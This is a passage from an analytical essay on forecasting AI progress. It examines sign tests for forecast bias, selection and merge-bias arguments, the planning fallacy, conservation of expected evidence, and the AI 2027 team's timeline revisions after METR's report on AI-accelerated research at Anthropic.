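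AI's effect on AI research may be larger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. The report estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. That is a few months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate as they can check a benchmark score.

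Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google released about their employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the time horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI for the same models, and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best model of September 2026, benchmark scores implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's own work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

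The gap is real, but a ratio of 33 overstates the difference in ability if some of the tasks that employees set are impossible. METR's formula gives the size of this effect for a model with a 50% time horizon of 50 hours and an 80% horizon of 10 hours on feasible tasks, assuming that a fixed share of real tasks will fail whatever the model does.

| Share of tasks that cannot succeed | Measured 80% time horizon |
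|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours |
| 10% | 4.5 hours |
| 15% | 2 hours |
| 19% | 19 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, the measured horizon would be 32 times shorter than the true one, which would explain almost the whole gap at OpenAI. Nobody outside the company knows the true share, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. A constant share would not explain the slow growth, though, because the measured horizon would still double whenever the true one did. The growth could look slow because employees gave harder or vaguer tasks to better models, or it could really be slow.

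METR's update supports part of Naam's case. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Opus 5.5 rates "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. In the same week, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described performance as uneven across research work. The forecasts of rapid progress did well on tasks that a program can check, but nobody had recorded comparable forecasts for tasks that require judgment.

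### How to test for a lean

The simplest check for bias is a sign test, which counts how often the result beat the median forecast. If the forecasts are unbiased and the questions independent, each result is equally likely to land on either side, like a coin toss. Steinhardt's first round, the AI questions in the 2022 tournament and the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey give 13 results, of which 11 beat the median. The chance of at least 11 heads in 13 tosses is

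(78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 1.1%

where 78, 13 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 11, 12 and 13 heads. That looks like strong evidence of fast surprises.

The sign test counts FrontierMath, which beat its forecast by less than a point, the same as MATH, which beat its forecast by almost 38 points. Each result's percentile in its forecast distribution uses more of the information. If forecasts are unbiased, the average percentile of *n* independent results should be close to 50, with a standard deviation of 28.9/√*n*. An average of 65 across twenty results would be 2.3 standard deviations too high, which should happen by chance about once in a hundred times. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. In the Metaculus tournament, when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Those forecast intervals were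 too narrow, and moving the median would not fix that.

Both tests assume that the questions are independent, but these questions are related. MATH and MMLU appear in two of the three sets, and a better language model raises scores on many benchmarks at once. The 13 results fall into about five groups: mathematics, reading and exams, video, robustness, and work on a computer. In every group except robustness, most results showed faster progress than forecast. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in five tosses 19% of the time, so four groups out of five is weak evidence that progress tends to be faster than forecast.

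In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000, and the forecasts would be hard to defend. But if a single cause, such as faster progress in language models, would produce all four together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or one in 43, and the forecasters might have made one mistake rather than four.

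Statisticians often express this as an effective number of questions,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between results. With 13 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 2.8. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, or 3.3 in this case. Forecasts for different years or different technologies help more.

Traders seem to believe that surprising results have a common cause. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the probability on a betting market that P versus NP would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz considers the rise an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

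Even if the questions were independent, detecting a modest asymmetry would require a much longer record. About 20 questions would usually be enough if 80% of results beat the median forecast in the long run, but it would take about 200 if only 60% did.

### How the choice of questions matters

Forecasting questions favor the abilities that AI developers find easiest to improve. Organizers need questions with clear answers, so they ask about scores, medals and proofs. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, also needs answers that a program can check. A tournament on competition mathematics will therefore probably show faster progress than one on management or teaching, even if the forecasters are equally good.

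Developers also train for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that some people's jobs consist of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. Yet SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark in the AI Digest survey where the result fell short of the median forecast, partly because respondents had taken this effort into account. They underestimated Cybench by 20 points after reasoning, among other things, that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Developers' attention to a benchmark is a reason to expect fast progress on it, but that progress should not surprise forecasters who already know about the attention.

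The record score on a benchmark is the best of many attempts, and it can only rise. A forecaster who imagines one typical team using one known method will tend to guess too low. Minerva, for example, combined a large model, extra training on mathematical text, written-out reasoning and a vote among many answers. Failed attempts by other teams did not lower the record. In METR's trial, by contrast, every task counted, including those where AI slowed the programmer down.

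Revenue is the best evidence that the choice of questions doesn't explain everything. It depends on whether customers find AI worth paying for, and it was still nearly twice what a group that expected rapid progress had forecast. But this is only one result, and sales can grow because of marketing or a wider range of products as well as better models.

Questions also differ in how long they stay open. The Riemann forecast has already produced a fast surprise, while a forecast of 2042 for the twin prime conjecture cannot produce a slow one until after that year. More questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

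## Why helpful and harmful surprises may not cancel

The forecasting record has too few independent results for a count to show whether surprises more often speed up or slow down progress, but the way people do research might still favor one direction. One simple argument is that helpful surprises accumulate while harmful ones disappear, which would make capabilities arrive earlier than forecast. An equally simple argument is that the worst setback determines when a capability arrives, which would make it arrive later.

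### Keeping what works

The argument that surprises tend to speed up progress rests on researchers' ability to drop methods that disappoint. Researchers don't know how much a new method will help until they test it, and it may turn out better or worse than they expected. If it is better, they keep it, and every later system benefits. If it is worse, they go back to the old method, having lost some time and computing power. So even if good and bad surprises are equally common, the gains from the good ones accumulate and researchers avoid most of the harm from the bad ones.

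The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let *X* be a method's effect on capability, on a logarithmic scale, and suppose that *X* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. If developers had to adopt every method they tried, the average effect would be zero. If they can drop the failures, a method contributes *X* when *X* is positive and nothing otherwise, and the average is

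E[max(0, *X*)] = ∫₀^∞ *x* · e^(−*x*²/2*σ*²) / (*σ*√(2π)) d*x* = *σ*/√(2π) ≈ 0.4*σ*

The integral covers only positive values because failures contribute nothing. If *σ* is a 10% change in capability, each trial adds about 4% on average.

A field can make steady progress even if most of its ideas fail, as most of the transformer modifications that Google retested did. Suppose the typical idea makes a model worse by one standard deviation, so that only about one idea in six helps. Testing each idea and keeping only the successes still adds 0.08*σ* per attempt on average.

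The average gain is proportional to *σ*. If the argument is right, greater uncertainty about new methods is a reason to expect faster progress as well as to widen the forecast at both ends.

The economics paper *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes an organisation that can develop two technologies but will use only one. The safe technology would save 100 or 55, with equal probability. The risky one has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Their average savings are 77.5 and 48. If the organisation develops both and keeps the better one, the average saving is 110 before development costs, because the safe technology is still available when the risky one fails.

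Weitzman shows that the organisation should start with the risky technology, even though the safe one is cheaper and quicker to develop. The advantage is tiny in this example (an expected value of 56.3 compared with 55.9), but the principle is general. The searcher pays for every attempt and collects only the best result, so the best order for trying projects depends on how good their results might be and hardly at all on how bad. Developers who follow this rule will seek out uncertain projects, which makes *σ* larger.

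### What the trend already contains

A forecaster who extends a trend has already counted these gains. If developers test 50 methods a year and each adds 0.4*σ* on average, the trend rises by about 20*σ* a year, and only a departure from that would be a surprise. About two-thirds of single trials add less than the average, including the half that add nothing. Over many small trials, however, the total is almost as likely to exceed its average as to fall short of it.

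The selection argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that assume today's methods. OpenAI's extrapolation for GSM8K was such a forecast, and chain-of-thought prompting soon made it obsolete. The argument also implies that progress will outpace earlier trends if the search for new methods speeds up, for example because AI systems begin running many more experiments than people could.

Good finds may also get rarer. In Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), researchers draw new techniques at random from a fixed distribution. They can keep using any technique they find, so the economy's technical capability never falls, but every improvement raises the standard the next one must beat. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in research brings a smaller improvement, because the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard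 deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) tries to explain why American research employment rose sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. To reproduce steady productivity growth, Kortum has to assume a Pareto distribution, which has a very long upper tail. Each improvement is then, on average, the same percentage better than the last, but research still has to keep increasing for that growth to continue.

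In this model, progress is proportional to the percentage growth in all the research done so far. If research effort has been doubling every year and then levels off, progress falls to about 58% of its old rate in the first year and 32% by the third, even though no methods have been lost. Anyone who extends the AI trend is therefore also assuming that research effort will keep growing. Anthropic's computing budget has been growing about fourfold a year, which no company can keep up indefinitely.

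Developers can reject a training method that doesn't work, but they can't reject a shortage of text, electricity or money. If chip deliveries fall by a third, developers can't go back to last year's supply. They may find a substitute, as they did when reinforcement learning made up for disappointing pretraining, but the shortage still offsets some of the gains from good surprises. Developers also can't reject a bad method before they know it is bad, as with the training recipe that Chinchilla corrected.

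Noisy tests cause a related problem, because developers keep some methods that only appeared to help. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the disappointment that follows when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. The reference article *Optimizer's curse* quotes its example of three options that are all worth exactly zero. If each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one, the best-looking option seems to be worth 0.85 on average. Noise weakens the selection argument but doesn't defeat it. If the errors in developers' tests are as large as *σ*, keeping everything that tests well will appear to add 0.56*σ* per trial but will really add 0.28*σ*.

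### When every part has to arrive

The mirror argument applies to goals with several necessary parts. Suppose a system needs three components, and the arrival date of each follows an independent bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation *σ*. Each component has an even chance of arriving by the mean date, so the chance that all three have arrived by then is only one in eight. The system has to wait for the last one, which on average comes

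3*σ*/(2√π) ≈ 0.85*σ*

after the mean date. If any one of the three would be enough, the calculation is the same in reverse, and the expected date is 0.85*σ* earlier. With *σ* at six years and each component expected in 2040, needing all three moves the expected date to 2045, and needing only one moves it to 2035. Every component has a symmetric forecast in both cases.

The shifts shrink if the components depend on a common cause. When every pair of components has correlation *r*, both shifts are multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 0.85*σ* to 0.6*σ*.

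Project managers call this delay merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. One milestone for a Coast Guard ship had 57 separate paths leading into it. Even if each had been 99% likely to be on time, independently of the rest, the chance of meeting the milestone on time would have been only 56%. In an example from PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis*, a project with three parallel paths takes 24 days on average, while the usual method of adding up the task times on the longest path gives 17.

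This delay, too, surprises only forecasters who leave it out. GAO advises simulating the whole schedule, which moves the expected date later before anything has gone wrong. A trend in how long finished products took would also include the delay.

Economists have a similar idea about output. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) describes models in which one weak link can hold back a whole product, including one named after the O-ring, the faulty seal involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Weak links also limit how much AI can speed up research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Charles Jones finds that research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks for producing ideas. If a project has ten equally long steps and AI makes nine of them instant, the project goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in those nine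 steps will help. Bottlenecks don't have to be permanent, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also cites a 2026 model in which growth can still accelerate without limit if task automation advances fast enough.

### The planning fallacy

People may also be too optimistic about the parts. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in a thesis they had nearly finished. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

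Large projects have a similar record. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's database went over budget, over schedule or both. Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* estimates that about one in ten very large projects is on schedule. Some of these underestimates are probably deliberate. Buehler and his co-authors note that sponsors may promise low costs and early dates to win approval.

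The students predicted badly because they imagined how the work would go instead of remembering how earlier work had gone. The bias disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past experience with the new prediction. Extending a trend similarly bases a prediction on past results, so it probably doesn't need a further correction for the planning fallacy.

In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away respectively. Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for delays. Kokotajlo replied that the planning fallacy applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, and that nobody halves the slope of the steady growth in computer chip power to allow for it. He accepted that his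 own early scenarios relied on imagined steps, but said he had already doubled the time they would take. He could easily picture AI reaching that level in 2025, two years away, so he gave 2027 as his median.

Kokotajlo's distinction seems right, but it protects only the part of a forecast that extrapolates a trend. A trend in test scores doesn't show when a company will have a product that customers can rely on, and forecasters usually fill that gap by imagining steps. Cotra also expected delay because the date was so close. When the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubt about almost any component makes "longer" more likely, because there is little room for it to come sooner.

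The fallacy also seems to depend on who makes the forecast. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long other people would take. A company announcing its own product is in the students' position, and Tesla's promise of a million robotaxis fits the pattern. Most participants in forecasting tournaments are observers, and the superforecasters among them were too pessimistic about AI at the mathematical olympiad. University assignments are very different from frontier AI, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it does mean evidence about late construction projects can't be applied directly to an outsider's forecast of a benchmark.

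### Many routes or many parts

Which argument is stronger depends on whether the goal has many routes, any one of which is enough, or many parts that are all necessary. Most goals have some of each. In the table, the routes' dates are independent, and each follows a bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of six years.

| What the goal requires | Shift in the expected date |
|---|---|
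| Any one of three routes | 5.1 years earlier |
| Three parts, with three possible routes to each | 1.3 years earlier |
| One part, with one route | None |
| Three parts, two with three routes each and one with a single route | 1.7 years later |
| Three parts, with one route to each | 5.1 years later |

Needing three parts doesn't have to cause a delay if developers have several ways to supply each one. But if one part can be supplied in only one way, the shift changes from 1.3 years earlier to 1.7 years later. A forecaster should look for the part with the fewest alternatives, because improvements to the other parts can't make up for it.

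Researchers can raise the score on a mathematics benchmark in many ways, and only the best attempt sets the record. The selection argument therefore predicts that progress will come sooner than forecast, and it mostly has. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil thought AI might win gold at the olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. The argument is weaker near the top of the scale, because a perfect score requires solving every problem and so can't come until the hardest one is solved.

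Replacing a whole occupation is much closer to the case of many necessary parts. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes jobs as bundles of tasks. As AI takes over some tasks, the job shifts toward what AI can't yet do. He counts about half a dozen barriers between a capable model and a useful assistant, including unreliability, cost, missing context and web pages written to mislead the model. If six such barriers have independent dates with equal spreads, the last falls 1.27*σ* later than the average one. Mistakes are also harder to discard at work than on a test. Narayanan points out that a research tool writing a poor report does less damage than a shopping agent buying the wrong thing.

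Some tasks may remain impossible to automate for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy in which an essential physical task cannot be automated, and finds that it still needs human labor however much computing power becomes available. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the order of tasks also matters. If the tasks AI can do are scattered among tasks that only people can do, each switch requires a handover, and the savings are smaller than the share of automated tasks would suggest.

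Cotra doubts that the barriers are as separate as Narayanan's list implies. She thinks one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples, may explain most of the unreliability. If so, an advance in one of those abilities could remove several barriers at once. The dates when the barriers are overcome would then be strongly correlated, and the delay would be much shorter than 1.27*σ*.

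She also separates the date when AI has replaced every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, from the date of its first explosive consequences, which could come from any one of many uses. If the dates for ten sectors were independent, with a standard deviation of six years, the first sector would on average be about 18 years ahead of the last. Two forecasters could agree about every sector and still expect surprises in opposite directions, because one is forecasting the first sector and the other the last.

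One participant in the 2023 dialogue later reported both kinds of surprise in a comment on *AI Timelines*. AI had improved almost twice as fast as the participant expected at computer tasks that take people a few hours. But the participant had also expected that, around the time AI could do half-hour programming tasks, an assistant would be able to book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods. When the comment was written, AI could do longer programming tasks, but no assistant was good enough for the participant to use. These are recollections without probabilities, but they fit the distinction between routes and parts. The programming tasks needed one capable system, while the assistant also needed to be reliable enough to trust with money.

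## Can a forecaster expect surprises in one direction?

That participant had underestimated AI at programming and overestimated it at running errands. Someone with that record might well expect to make the same mistakes again. But anyone who expects next year's results to show faster progress than they have forecast should change their forecast now.

### Today's probability as an average

Take a forecaster who thinks the next frontier model has a 60% chance of beating the trend in time horizons. If it does, the forecaster will give some milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and if it doesn't, a 25% chance. Today's probability has to be the weighted average:

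0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

The proof takes one step. Call the milestone *H* and the good result *E*. Either *H* happens along with *E* or it happens without *E*, so

P(*H*) = P(*E*) · P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) · P(*H* given not *E*)

and the right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities the forecaster might hold afterwards. The same reasoning works for any number of possible results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this rule conservation of expected evidence in a 2007 essay. A forecaster in the example who gives only 30% today expects to go up by ten points on average, and should go up by ten points now.

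The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes breaking the rule. He had estimated a 5% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that developers would build systems advanced enough to cause one. Together these implied he would put the risk below 8% once such systems existed. On reflection he expected to be much more worried than that, so 5% was already too low. He blames a gut feeling that responds to a new machine only when it arrives, even if he had predicted it. Someone who extends a capability trend without quite believing it could make the same mistake, and be surprised by a model that is exactly on trend.

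The rule assumes that the later judgment will be sound. Carlsmith gives the example of people who are afraid of flying. They know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand.

### Unequal directions

A forecaster can obey the rule and still expect most revisions to go the same way. For example, a forecast of 50% could have an 80% chance of rising to 55% and a 20% chance of falling to 30%, which average out to 50%. Someone who thinks that AI usually improves a little faster than forecast, but occasionally meets a serious obstacle, should expect this pattern. The reverse pattern, with frequent small falls and occasional large rises, fits a field that depends on rare, large discoveries.

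How far a forecaster can expect to move is also limited. The chance of a probability ever growing *x*-fold is at most 1/*x*, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average future forecast above today's. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a gold-level olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so to be consistent they had to be at least 95% sure that they would never consider it as likely as not.

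Carlsmith adds that evidence should usually move people toward the truth. In the example with the 40% forecast, the forecaster's next probability will average about 44% if the milestone is going to arrive by 2030 and 37.5% if it isn't. People who think a milestone is unlikely should therefore generally expect to become more confident that it won't happen, and should worry if their probability keeps rising.

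### Dates that drift

Probabilities and mean dates follow the rule, but median dates don't have to. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a capability will arrive in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2050, and will soon learn which. The median is 2030. It will either stay there or jump to 2050, so the forecaster knows it can't move earlier. The mean is 2038, and the average of the two possible new dates, weighted by their probabilities, is also 2038.

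More generally, a forecast's median ends up at the actual date once the event happens, and the forecaster's best estimate of the average actual date is the mean. On average, the median therefore has to drift toward the mean. Most AI timelines have a long late tail, which puts the mean later than the median, so the forecaster should expect the median to move later on average. (If there is some chance that the event never happens, no finite mean exists. The forecaster can then apply the rule only to probabilities, such as the chance of arrival before 2030.)

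The expected date also moves later as time passes without the event. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year from 2027, the mean date is 2036. After a year without the event, it is 2037. The forecaster had a 90% chance of moving the date back by one year and a 10% chance of seeing the event nine years before the mean date, so the expected change was zero. But everyone still publishing forecasts of the event is in the 90% group, so their dates will tend to move later even if they are all perfect forecasters.

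A year without the event is also weak evidence against someone who gave it a small chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories, one that each new delivery of weapons to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike and one that the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds should still give the first theory 48.5% after three deliveries and no strike. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it doesn't, someone who started with even odds between his forecast and a rival's forecast of no chance should still give his about 48%.

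### A test for too much movement

The rule is hard to check from one revision, because nobody else can see what a forecaster expected to learn. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a test that needs only the sequence of probabilities. They measure the uncertainty in a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty, and the movement from *p* to *q* as (*q* − *p*)². For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

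The proof follows from the rule about averages. Subtracting the reduction in uncertainty from the movement leaves

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Today's *p* is known, and the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of this expression is zero.

The forecaster who has an 80% chance of moving from 50% to 55% and a 20% chance of falling to 30% shows how it works:

| New probability | Chance | Movement | Remaining uncertainty |
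|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.2100 |
| Average | | 0.0100 | 0.2400 |

Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.24 on average, which matches the movement.

Someone who switches between 40% and 60% after every model release never becomes more certain, because uncertainty is 0.24 at both levels, but ten switches add up to a movement of 0.40. A correct forecaster would have at most a 1.7% chance of making ten such switches in a row. Excess movement means the person tends to drift back toward 50%. The usual causes are overreacting to each piece of news and forgetting what earlier news showed. Too little movement suggests either a weak response to news or a habit of reading everything as support for a first impression.

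In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed very short-term changes.

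The test often misses a long series of small revisions in one direction. In one of their examples, a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, so each quiet day raises his chances slightly and a single gaffe would reduce them to zero. If he wins, an observer who reasoned correctly will have raised the probability of his winning every day. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that only a sudden shock could stop AI from reaching some goal should expect to revise upward most of the time.

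A series of dates alone is also not enough to apply the test, because whether a two-year revision is large depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. With a measure of that uncertainty, we can use a similar rule, which is that the expected squared movement in the mean date equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. For example, a forecast with a standard deviation of six years has a variance of 36, so the forecaster can expect the squared revisions before the event to total 36, the equivalent of nine revisions of two years each.

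### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published an unusually full record of how its views changed. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over all programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but his median was already 2028, and other team members had later medians. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. In January 2026, several newspapers overstated the delay because they compared the project's new medians with 2027 rather than with its earlier medians.

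*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's and his co-author Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) later moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
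|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in December 2022, and it slipped by about three and a half years in just over three years. The median date for an event with the same chance of happening every year would have slipped nearly as much over that period if the event hadn't happened.

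AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of the lengthening to better modelling rather than new results. Published at the end of December, it moved the project's modelled date for full automation of programming three to five years later. Of a five-year delay, about two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements and had a bug. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another. Changes to other estimates made up the last year, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than predicted.

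Conservation of expected evidence does not cover corrections of this kind. Its proof assumes that forecasters already know everything that follows from their beliefs, and a bug shows that they didn't. Forecasters can still expect to find some mistakes, and Lifland had set his 2025 median later than the model's to allow for them.

Kokotajlo kept his median at the model's estimate and widened the forecast at both ends, much as Shah had advised in 2022. But he also had private information that suggested earlier dates, and he expected his next revision, one to three months later, to be toward earlier dates. If he expected his probabilities for earlier dates to rise on average, he should have raised them immediately. He could have been consistent if he also saw a smaller chance of a large move toward later dates, though he didn't mention one.

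In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and put progress on the numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The graders averaged the 15 predictions by category because seven were about computing power; averaging them individually would have given 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

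A single figure for the pace hides such differences. A critique in Second Thoughts argued that the grade mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-center construction, while the estimated speedup of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The project replied that revenue, a better sign of practical use, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

The forecasts reversed direction in April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to progress in the previous three to five months, which was faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements from METR. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon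 he thought AI would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, with a central estimate of 75%. The graders had dropped the predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, so the change of questions may explain part of the increase. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier but became more confident because new methods gave similar answers. One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current speedup at a factor of 2 and thought full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028. Surveys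 of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. This is one of the few fast surprises in AI for which a dated probability exists. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would be able to replace all human AI researchers before 2029. In November all the authors expected AI to reach that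 point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

These large swings don't by themselves show that the forecasters overreacted. The squares of Lifland's AGI revisions from April 2025 to April 2026 add up to about 10 squared years, and a cut of roughly five years in November would add 25 more. A forecast with a standard deviation of six years would move that much on average. In December 2025 Lifland's 80% interval for full automation of programming ran from 2027 to 2085, so his uncertainty was probably wide enough to account for the revisions. The test can't settle whether he overreacted, because he reported medians and the event hasn't happened yet.

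The order of the revisions looks slightly more suspicious. Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later four times, and then he moved it earlier three times in a row. Seven coin tosses have an 11% chance of switching between heads and tails no more than once. Runs like these could mean he tends to correct too little at first, though some of the revisions were successive reports of the same change in the model.

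### How much to correct at once

After repeated misses on the same side, a forecaster has to decide how much of the error was bias and how much was luck. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the biases the forecaster thought plausible beforehand, and *s* the typical size of a miss due to luck alone. If both follow bell curves, the forecaster should correct by this share of the average miss:

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²/*m*)

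where *m* is the effective number of misses, which is smaller than the actual number if the same luck affected several of them. The table assumes that *τ* and *s* are equal.

| Number of misses | Luck is independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 13 | 93% | 74% | 58% |

A forecaster whose predictions on four independent questions were each a year too late should move similar forecasts almost ten months earlier. If the four results were closely linked, a shift of seven months is enough, and nine more linked misses would hardly change that. In either case, the forecaster should make the whole correction immediately, because spreading it over several updates would make the later ones predictable and so violate the rule.

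The November revisions were closely linked. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly toward earlier dates because of METR's findings, and Lifland's group had used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its methods. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Dwarkesh Patel changed their forecasts in the same weeks. Treating all of these revisions as separate reasons to expect faster progress would count METR's report several times.

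The report leaves much room for doubt. METR gave a wide range, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who had given a speedup of 1.7 a 4% chance should reach even odds only if the report was 24 times as likely with a speedup that large as without one. If it was five times as likely, the chance rises to 17%.

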